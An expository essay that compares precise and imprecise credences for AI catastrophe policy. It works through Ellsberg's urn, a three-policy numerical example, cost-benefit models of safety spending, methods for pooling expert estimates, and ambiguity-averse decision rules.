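# How AI catastrophe policy changes under imprecise versus precise credences

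## Precise and imprecise credences, with a worked choice between three AI policies

A government deciding how to regulate advanced AI needs some view of how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Estimates of that probability differ by factors of 100 or more. The government can reduce them to one probability and act on it, or it can keep a range and choose a policy without singling out any number in the range. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have long debated these two approaches, mostly using examples about coins and urns.

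The choice between a single probability and a range could matter a good deal for decisions about AI development, pauses and safety spending. With a single probability, the standard rule is to pick the policy with the highest expected value. A range requires a further rule. Some candidates give extra weight to the pessimistic end, some leave several policies permissible, and some favour a policy that does tolerably well across the whole range.

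### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is possible but less likely than not. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis use "standard Bayesianism" for the view that a probability function can model a person's credences, with one precise number for every claim the person has considered. These numbers have to follow the rules of probability. A claim that is certain gets 1, and the credences in two claims that cannot both be true add up to the credence that one or the other is true. So someone with a credence of 0.02 that there will be a catastrophe has a credence of 0.98 that there will be none.

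Expected value connects credences to choices. Take each possible outcome of an option, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results:

expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × value of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × value of outcome 2) + …

A bet that pays 100 dollars with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of about 33 dollars. This calculation requires a scale on which each additional unit of value counts as much as the one before.

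A precise credence is clearly right for some claims. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, describes a biased coin that has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern in the sequence. A credence of 0.83 in heads on the next toss is hard to dispute. A precise credence is much harder to choose in another of Elga's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and an onlooker has to decide how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste.

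In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton makes a related point with the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847, an answer most people would find silly. But the rain example alone might show only that people dislike spurious digits, which rounding to "about a half" would fix. The bag is a harder case because it is unclear what number one would be rounding. Elga nevertheless concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has sharp probabilities, because an agent without them can mishandle a series of bets. On the other side, DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that there may sometimes be no answer to whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely, or exactly as likely.

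### Credal sets and credal intervals

A precise credence is a single number, while an imprecise credence is a range or set of numbers, none of which has special standing. A whole state of imprecise belief is usually represented by a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion on every question, and the members' opinions together represent the beliefs of one person (or one government). Precise credences are the case where the committee has only one member.

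For any one event, the lowest and highest probabilities on the committee are the ends of a credal interval. Mathematicians often require the set to be closed and convex, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) does in defining it for a theory of AI regulation. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two probability functions in it, and a closed set contains its own boundary. The probabilities of a single event then form an unbroken interval that includes its endpoints.

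Credal sets can distinguish between knowing that a coin is fair and knowing nothing about its bias. Consider two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and everyone knows it is fair. Nobody has ever tossed the other or knows anything about its bias. A precise Bayesian who sees no reason to favour either side will give heads a credence of 0.5 for both coins. Someone using credal sets will give heads 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

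The precise Bayesian can reply that the two credences differ in how they respond to evidence. One more toss hardly changes the credence about the familiar coin but changes the credence about the untested coin a lot. This is correct, and it captures much of what people mean by a well-founded belief. But it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the familiar coin today, since both bets have the same expected value. A large part of the dispute is over whether such a preference needs a reason or is simply a mistake.

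A credal interval can be wide because evidence is scarce or because it conflicts, so its width is not a reliable measure of how much evidence there is. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses have examined a coin, and one reports a bias towards heads while the other reports a bias towards tails. The interval may stay wide even though there is more evidence than before.

Precise judgements can also produce wide intervals. Suppose officials assign a probability of 60% to AI systems becoming able to seize a country's infrastructure and 30% to developers' methods of control failing, and suppose a disaster requires both. If the officials know nothing about how the two are connected, the probability of disaster could be anything from 0 to 30%. It is 0 if control fails only where the systems are too weak to seize infrastructure, and 30% if it fails only where they are strong enough. Multiplying the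 two figures gives 18%, but that assumes the two events are independent, which the officials have no evidence for.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described a choice that has shaped this debate. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then, with the same urn, between bets III and IV. A winning bet pays $100.

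| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. In both choices they take the bet whose chance of winning they know. Such a bet involves risk, meaning that its outcome is uncertain but the probability is known. Bets II and III also involve ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over otherwise similar options with unknown ones.

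No single probability function fits these two preferences. If a person maximises expected value and has credences r, b and y in red, black and yellow, preferring I to II requires r to be greater than b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y to be greater than r + y, so b must be greater than r. These requirements contradict each other, whatever the size of the prize.

The preferences also violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on a payoff they share. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with a prize for yellow added to both. Savage had shown that people whose choices obey this principle and a few others act as though they assigned a probability to every event. Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people still wanted to keep their choices after working through the conflict, and that Savage was among them when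 last tested.

These were informal observations, and the pattern is not universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as robust across many experimental subjects, but also cites experiments by Binmore and colleagues (2012) and Voorhoeve and colleagues (2016) that suggest it is rarer than people had thought. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) suggest that people treat the odds as something an opponent could manipulate. For example, someone offering a bet on black may have filled the urn with yellow balls. If this fully explains the pattern, the urn gives a government little reason to avoid ambiguity about AI, because no opponent has set the odds of an AI catastrophe. And even if everyone chose I and IV, that would not settle whether those choices are rational.

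A credal set can represent what the ambiguity-averse chooser believes. Every member of the set assigns red a probability of 1/3, while the probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3 across the set. One of several rules for acting on a credal set is to judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. Someone who followed this rule would choose I (1/3 against 0) and IV (2/3 against 1/3), which is the common pattern.

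In every member of the set, the credences in black and yellow add up to exactly 2/3, so a bet on "black or yellow" carries no ambiguity. Someone who saw only the separate intervals for black and yellow could not work this out, because the intervals leave out how the two credences are related within the set.

### Spread-out outcomes, averaged probabilities and credal sets

Three kinds of uncertainty call for different treatment, though people often confuse them. One is the spread of possible outcomes under a single known distribution. A lottery ticket with a known one-in-a-million chance of a fortune has widely spread outcomes but no ambiguity. A government may well dislike such gambles when the bad outcome is severe, which is an attitude to risk rather than ambiguity. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses separate parameters for the two attitudes, one for the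 bad tail of the outcomes and one for ignorance about which distribution holds. A rule that guards only against ambiguity will accept a known, severe danger whenever the expected outcome is favourable.

A person can also be unsure about a probability but assign weights to its possible values. If someone thinks that every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the average is 30 out of 90. This gives a single credence of 1/3 in drawing black, the same as for red, so an expected-value maximiser would be indifferent between bets I and II. Unequal weights could give a different number, but the proof above rules out every number.

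A credal set has no weights on its members and therefore no weighted average. Ellsberg allowed, for the sake of discussion, that people can always weight the possible distributions and arrive at a composite. He argued that they may then ask how far to rely on that composite when they act. Their answer cannot change the weights, because the weights should already reflect everything that bears on the distributions' relative likelihoods.

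For the same reason, a credal interval is not an error bar around a hidden precise credence that more introspection would reveal. If each chooser in Ellsberg's experiment had a precise credence in black and merely found it hard to report, some probability function would fit the choices, but none does. This argument applies only to people who make the Ellsberg choices and stand by them. Anyone who thinks those choices are confused can still treat intervals as unfinished precise estimates.

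### Two meanings of "ambiguity"

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight each drew a distinction related to Ellsberg's, separating risk from uncertainty for which people have no probabilities. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (Sunstein 2024) discusses this history, with AI as one possible application. Ellsberg's urn lies between risk and this kind of uncertainty, because the chooser knows that exactly a third of the balls are red but cannot settle on one distribution.

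In writing on precaution and technology, "ambiguity" often means something different from what Ellsberg meant. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, uses it for disputes about how to frame and value outcomes. In his account, much of the controversy over genetically modified crops is about what counts as harm, whether damage to health, to ecosystems, to rural livelihoods, or to control over intellectual property. Such a dispute can continue after everyone knows what happened. In an earlier article, Stirling described ambiguity as experts' disagreement over the framing of options, contexts, outcomes, benefits or harms. He uses "uncertainty" for the absence of any firm basis for probabilities, which is much closer to Ellsberg's "ambiguity".

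AI policy can involve ambiguity in Stirling's sense and none in Ellsberg's. For example, two officials might agree that there is a 2% chance of a future in which AI systems make all the important decisions and people live in comfort, but disagree about whether that future would be a catastrophe. From here on, "ambiguity" has Ellsberg's meaning.

### Three policies and one unknown probability

We can compare the rival decision rules by applying them to the same small numerical example. The payoffs are invented to show how the rules work, so we can't use them to settle questions about real policy.

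A government can choose between three policies, called continue, safeguards and pause. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if AI development continues without new restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefit minus 1,000 times the probability of catastrophe under that policy.

| Policy | Benefit | Probability of catastrophe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | p | 10 − 1000p |
| Safeguards | 8 | p/2 | 8 − 500p |
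| Pause | 0 | p/10 | −100p |

Safeguards cost 2 units of benefit and halve the risk. A pause gives up the whole benefit and leaves a tenth of the risk, since a pause may come too late or leak. The scores are expected values in the sense above. Under continue, for instance, there is a probability p of an outcome worth 10 − 1000 = −990 and a probability 1 − p of an outcome worth 10, and the weighted sum is 10 − 1000p. (The benefit counts in full even if catastrophe follows, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

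As p rises, continue loses points fastest and pause slowest, so the best policy changes. Continue and safeguards tie when 10 − 1000p = 8 − 500p, which gives p = 0.4%. Safeguards and pause tie when 8 − 500p = −100p, which gives p = 2%. Continue is therefore best below 0.4%, safeguards between 0.4% and 2%, and pause above 2%. Continue and pause also tie at about 1.1%, but this does not affect the choice because safeguards score higher than both there.

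The switching points depend heavily on the figure of 1,000. If a catastrophe counted as 10,000, both would be ten times lower, at 0.04% and 0.2%. Using a single figure also assumes agreement on what a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, which leaves out ambiguity in Stirling's sense. The example also makes the generous assumption that the effects of safeguards and of a pause are known, so that only p is uncertain.

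I use two credal intervals for p throughout, a narrow one from 0.1% to 3% and a wide one from 0.1% to 25%. These figures resemble published estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists tend to be more pessimistic about AI than generalist forecasters. The scores at the ends of the intervals and at the switching points are as follows.

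| p | Continue | Safeguards | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 7.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.4% | 6 | 6 | −0.4 |
| 2% | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| 3% | −20 | −7 | −3 |
| 25% | −240 | −117 | −25 |

The scores in the table are comparable only within a row, because all three depend on the same unknown, p. On the narrow interval, scores for continue range from −20 to 9 and scores for safeguards from −7 to 7.5, but no value of p gives continue −20 and safeguards 7.5. The colours in the urn are linked in a similar way, since each extra black ball means one fewer yellow ball.

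An official who gave equal weight to the two ends of the narrow interval would have a precise credence of 1.55%. At that value, continue scores −5.5, safeguards 0.25 and pause −1.55, so safeguards are the best policy. An official whose credence is the interval itself has no such average, which is awkward because each of the three policies is best somewhere between 0.1% and 3%, as the table shows.

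The same holds on the wide interval, since both intervals contain both switching points. Widening the interval therefore adds no new candidate for the best policy, but it increases how far continue falls short of pause at the pessimistic end, from 17 points at 3% to 215 points at 25%. At the optimistic end of either interval, pause falls short of continue by 9.1 points.

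## Expected value with a single probability

A government can admit that it has little evidence about p and still settle on one value as its best judgement, without having to believe that the value is accurate. It will end up with some policy whatever it believes, and a single probability lets it compare the possible policies on one scale.

### Why settle on one number

*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, makes this case for American regulators. It proposes amending Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing regulations, so that agencies would quantify the costs and benefits of policies that affect catastrophic risks. It argues against the idea of "deep uncertainty", under which some events have no usable probability. People who insist that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist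 attack on the subway still take the subway, and would presumably stay at home if they thought an attack likely. The economist Milton Friedman concluded that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

A related argument is that someone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however events turn out. The usual reply is that a sensible person can decline strange bets. Phillips-Robins answers that policymakers cannot, because doing nothing about a risk is also a policy, with its own costs and benefits.

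This shows that a government must choose, but not that it must have a single credence. In the running example, a government that adopts safeguards acts as if p were between 0.4% and 2%. Its choice doesn't reveal a more exact value, and it could have chosen safeguards without consulting any value of p. People who make the Ellsberg choices also choose, yet no probability function fits their choices. The argument therefore needs the further premise that choices which fit no probability function are mistaken.

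The article is more convincing against the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against grave threats even when nobody knows how probable they are. One version of the principle is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a heart drug will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of seriously harming millions of people. Regulators following this rule would reject the drug, and they would have to reject almost everything else, since nothing is completely safe. With AI, too, both options have dangers, because stopping it might mean forgoing cures for major diseases. Regulators could ignore dangers below some threshold of plausibility, but they would need probabilities to set the threshold. These objections apply to rules based only on the worst outcome. A rule based on the lowest expected value across a credal set would allow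 the drug, as long as every member of the set gave the harm a probability of 0.001%.

Uncertainty about a probability also averages out in a one-off decision. Suppose officials think that p is either 0.1% or 25% and give each value a credence of one half. Continue scores 9 in the first case and −240 in the second. The average, −115.5, is also its score at the average probability of 12.55%, because each extra percentage point of p lowers its score by 10. The same holds for safeguards and pause, so officials who have to choose today need only the average probability. The spread would matter if they could find out more before choosing, just as a homeowner who thinks there is a 10% chance of an electrical fire would want to know whether a notoriously bad electrician did the wiring.

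Publishing a number also opens the trade-off to criticism. If officials state their value of p, the harm they attach to a catastrophe and the cost of each policy, opponents can change one input and see whether the recommendation changes. This is much harder when a minister speaks only of "serious risks".

Phillips-Robins's proposed amendment asks agencies to make a persuasive case in words as well as numbers, because a tiny probability of an enormous loss can dominate the calculation. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and an official who put a high enough value on human survival would have banned them because of that suggestion.

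### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the standard method to American spending to prevent catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Mostly following the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade, which means the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

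Shulman and Thornley then describe a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, in their judgement, cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A cut of that size saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If all the benefits arrive only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With a cut of 0.5 points, which they think is more realistic, and less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

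About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on the interests of future generations. Shulman and Thornley regard this as a political advantage, because voters would refuse the sacrifices required by a policy that gave overwhelming weight to future people. Cost-benefit analysis instead starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety.

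The weakest step is the assumption that the package cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim may well be right, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The package would still break even with a cut of about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error.

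AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total. With the same cautious values, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. That reduction is about 1/65 of the risk if p is 0.1% over the decade, and about 1/16,000 if p is 25%. Officials whose credences lie at opposite ends of the wide interval could therefore both approve the spending, provided they thought it would have even a modest effect.

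### How the safety budget grows with the risk

Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, considers much larger budgets in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Jones begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts believe that AI poses at least as large a risk. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

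Jones's baseline model assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best budget for reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Both calculations count only the welfare of people alive now.

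To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations and computed the best budget in each. Each simulation drew every input at random from a range in which all values were equally likely. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share of it from 0 to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. Spending a year's GDP was assumed to remove between 0 and 99% of the removable risk. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the risk could range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best budget was zero in about 13% of simulations. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending of $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify.

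The average of 8.1% doesn't tell an uncertain government what to spend. Each simulation finds the best budget for a government that knows its inputs, whereas a real government has to fix one budget without knowing them. To maximise expected value, it would work out the average payoff of each possible budget across all the simulations and choose the budget with the highest. This generally gives a different answer from averaging 10 million separate budgets. (Lashkari's version of Jones's analysis replaces the averaging with ambiguity aversion.)

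A simplified version of the model shows how the budget responds to disagreement about the risk. Suppose the government spends a share x of GDP each year for T years. The remaining risk is

δ(x) = δ0(1 − φ + φe^(−ξTx))

where δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Let V be the value of a life relative to income, and hold it fixed. The government wants to minimise x + δ(x)V, the cost of the spending plus the expected loss of life. One more unit of spending costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by δ0·φ·ξT·V·e^(−ξTx). The best budget is the one at which these are equal:

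x = ln(δ0·φ·ξT·V)/(ξT)

If the logarithm is negative, the best budget is zero. Otherwise, spending rises with the logarithm of the baseline risk, so each doubling of the risk adds the same amount to the budget.

The exact exponent in Jones's model is −T·ln(1 − ξ), which is close to ξT only when ξ is small. In the baseline, it is 6.93, while ξT is 5. With the exact exponent and Jones's V of about 120, each doubling of the risk adds 10 percentage points of GDP to the budget. The full model gives smaller budgets because each further dollar matters more to people as their consumption shrinks.

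| Risk without spending | Logarithmic rule | Jones's full model | Full model with matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 10.6% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 30.6% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 25% | 67% | 48% | 25% |

Jones reports the full model's budgets for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the 48% figure comes from solving the same equation for a risk of 25%. The risk grows fiftyfold between 0.5% and 25%, while the full model's budget grows less than sixfold. People who disagree widely about the risk would therefore disagree much less about the budget, provided they all agree that some spending is worthwhile. But the best budget is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%, so officials at the two ends of the wide interval would still disagree about whether to spend anything. The pause in the running example is all or nothing, and a small change in p near 2% can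 reverse the decision.

The budgets look too large by Jones's own figures. In the opening calculation, eliminating a 1% risk is worth 5–10% of income a year, yet in the baseline people pay 15.8% a year for ten years to remove a third of it. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but V in single years of income, and this mismatch seems to be the cause. Measuring both in decades reduces V to about 12 and gives the last column of the table. At a risk of 1%, the first dollar then buys a reduction in risk worth about 42 cents, so even the $100 billion a year would fail the test at baseline values. Spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%.

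The logarithmic shape remains after this correction, but the case for spending depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk. For the same money, Shulman and Thornley's package cuts the risk about 20 times as much as spending does in Jones's baseline, though the package also covers nuclear war and pandemics.

### How much risk is worth taking for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks whether to develop the technology at all. In the simplest model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g, say 10%, and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. The rule is to continue until

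v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. Another year of AI adds g to consumption but puts δ of everyone's remaining life at risk, so it is worth having only while δ·v(c) is less than g. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is currently around 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should run the AI until v reaches 10.

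How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which describes how much well-being people get from consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Life then gains value slowly, and v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than this, at a rate set by a parameter γ, which equals 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction for a 57% gain in consumption. When γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk.

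If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all under any of these utility functions. With logarithmic utility, doubling the annual risk therefore cuts the time society should run the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, but experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of two.

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting for three possible rewards.

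| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being has an upper limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because for an individual, a lower chance of dying from cancer can offset a higher chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

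Disagreement about the probability matters when the cutoff falls within the range of estimates. With γ at 2 and no medical benefits, the cutoff of 4.9% lies inside the wide interval, so the decision depends on which estimate the government believes. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoffs for γ at 2 and 3 are both above 25%, and going ahead has the higher expected value at every probability in the wide interval. Finding out whether AI would extend people's lives could therefore be more useful to a government than refining its estimate of p. However, the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all the cutoffs. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

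Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability into steps. They write

p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

where p1 is the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives, p2 that it then takes over the main decisions, p3 that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p4 that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they go wrong later. If p1 is 0.2 and the others are 0.1, the total is 0.38%, and if all four are 0.5, it is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner chose such values themselves to match well-known estimates, so the formula explains what an estimate might mean without providing evidence for it.

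The breakdown matters because different probabilities for the steps can produce the same total. In the model, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. A total of about 20% can come from four even chances, or from AI that is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over. The two cases offer different prospects for growth, so a planner who knew only the total couldn't tell how much the gamble was worth.

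Growiec and Prettner's analysis differs from Jones's mainly in that extinction can also come long after AI arrives, but its conclusions are similar. If well-being has an upper limit, they find that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. Without an upper limit, the gains from growth can outweigh the possibility of extinction, though the planner would still pay heavily for safety. One weakness, which they acknowledge and Jones's models share, is that the same parameter describes how people value extra consumption and determines how much extinction risk society accepts, and it is unclear whether one should be a guide to the other.

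### How to turn many estimates into one

Each of these calculations starts from a probability that somebody has already chosen. A government that consults experts will hear many probabilities, so it needs a rule for pooling them, or combining them into one.

Suppose one expert says 0.1% and another says 25%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 12.55%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. Multiplying these odds, taking the square root and converting back to a probability gives about 1.8%. A government could also ignore both experts and trust superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Growiec and Prettner list their estimate as 0.38%.

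| Chosen number | p | Continue | Safeguards | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.55% | −115.5 | −54.8 | −12.6 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | −7.9 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 6.2 | 6.1 | −0.4 |

A different policy is best at each of the three probabilities. At the superforecasters' figure, continue beats safeguards by only 6.2 to 6.1, so a government that trusted that figure would lose almost nothing by adopting safeguards anyway. For the narrow interval of 0.1% to 3%, the pooling method doesn't change the best policy, because safeguards are best at both means, 1.55% and about 0.55%.

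Each way of pooling suits a different view of why the experts disagree. If the government thinks that one of two experts is right but can't tell which, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. The geometric method is more natural if every estimate is a noisy reading of the same evidence. If a discovery leads every expert to double their odds, the geometrically pooled odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether the government pools before or after the discovery. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. But a single expert who answers zero makes the geometric result zero, however many others disagree.

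In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. One entrant asked 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic for the probabilities of six steps, all of which had to happen for advanced AI to escape control and cause a catastrophe. The entrant then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by drawing the answer for every step from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the six answers. The arithmetic mean of these forecasts was 9.65%, and the geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%. In the running example, maximizing expected value favors a pause at 9.65% and safeguards at 1.6%.

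The entrant emphasized the 1.6% figure and argued that we probably live in a low-risk world, because about half of the forecasts were below 3%. But 7.6% of the forecasts were above 35%, and the entrant treated these shares as the chances of living in each kind of world. Critics correctly pointed out that, on that reading, the most dangerous worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%, to the total risk, which is already more than 1.6%. The geometric mean may be a good way to pool different people's forecasts, but it is the wrong way to average over one's own uncertainty about possible worlds.

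Even the geometric figure depended on how the entrant handled the answers. Leaving out extreme answers raised it to about 7%. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers, instead of mixing answers from different people, gave 2.3%. In the running example, either change would be enough to switch the recommendation from safeguards to a pause.

A government could treat the choice of pooling method as another uncertainty and average over it too. Suppose it gives most of its credence to 1.8% and the rest to 12.55%. Once the higher figure gets a weight of about 2%, the overall probability passes 2% and the government's policy becomes a pause. The overall probability is therefore very sensitive to the weight officials give the highest estimates, and they may have little basis for choosing that weight.

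## Ambiguity-averse rules

Officials who cannot justify any particular weight for the highest estimates of p may want a decision rule that doesn't require one. Economists have developed several since the 1980s, largely to explain choices like those in Ellsberg's experiment. All of them give extra influence to the probabilities under which an option does badly.

### Maxmin

The maxmin rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. An option f has the value

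V(f) = the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over every P in C

where C is the credal set and E_P[u(f)] is the expected value of f under the probability function P.

In the running example every policy loses points as p rises, so each scores lowest at the top of the interval. On the narrow interval the lowest scores are −20 for continue, −7 for safeguards and −3 for pause, so a government that follows maxmin pauses. On the wide interval they are −240, −117 and −25, so it also pauses. The bottom of the interval doesn't affect the choice. If the top were 1.5%, the government would choose safeguards, and if the top were 0.3%, it would continue. Under maxmin, the government therefore pauses only when the top of the interval is high enough, not whenever somebody can imagine a disaster.

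In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which patterns of preference the rule matches. They kept most of the usual assumptions about rational choice but weakened one and added another. Under expected utility theory, if you prefer f to g, you should still prefer f to g after each is mixed with any third option in the same proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same outcome in every state of the world. They added uncertainty aversion, the assumption that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either.

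Ellsberg's urn shows why a mixture of two bets might be better than either bet alone. Someone who is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow can toss a fair coin to choose between them. Their chance of winning is then 1/3, however many of the sixty black and yellow balls are black. The coin removes the ambiguity, so people who dislike ambiguity have a reason to toss it. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet their conditions chooses as if by maxmin, with some closed and convex set of probability functions.

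### Weighting the worst case and the best

A less severe rule, called α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected values:

V(f) = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value

When α is 1, this rule is maxmin, and when α is 0, only the best case counts. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, derive the rule as a special case of a theory in which α can vary from one option to another. They wanted to separate how much ambiguity people perceive, which the credal set represents, from how they react to it. On this account, maxmin is the most averse reaction possible to a given perceived ambiguity.

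Because scores in the running example fall in a straight line as p rises, the α-maxmin value of each policy is simply its score at

p* = α × top of the interval + (1 − α) × bottom of the interval

On the narrow interval, the government continues when α is below about 0.10, adopts safeguards when α is between about 0.10 and 0.66, and pauses when α is higher. It switches at these points because p* passes 0.4% at the first and 2% at the second. On the wide interval, the switching points are about 0.01 and 0.08, so even a mostly optimistic government would pause.

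The arithmetic is the same as pooling two experts' estimates of 0.1% and 25%, with α as the weight on the second. A government that gave up on pooling because it couldn't justify a weight now has to justify α. Evidence about an expert's track record should change the weight on that expert's estimate, but α is a matter of attitude, and no forecast could show it to be wrong. This makes α harder for critics to challenge, though it may also make it easier to choose.

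### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, take a different approach, in which every probability function counts. The chooser works out the expected value of an option under each one, transforms each result with a function φ, and then averages the transformed results using weights μ:

V(f) = the sum over all P of μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)])

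If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as ordinary expected value. If φ is concave, it flattens as scores rise, so a drop of ten points matters more than a gain of ten. The chooser therefore dislikes options whose expected value depends heavily on which probability function is right.

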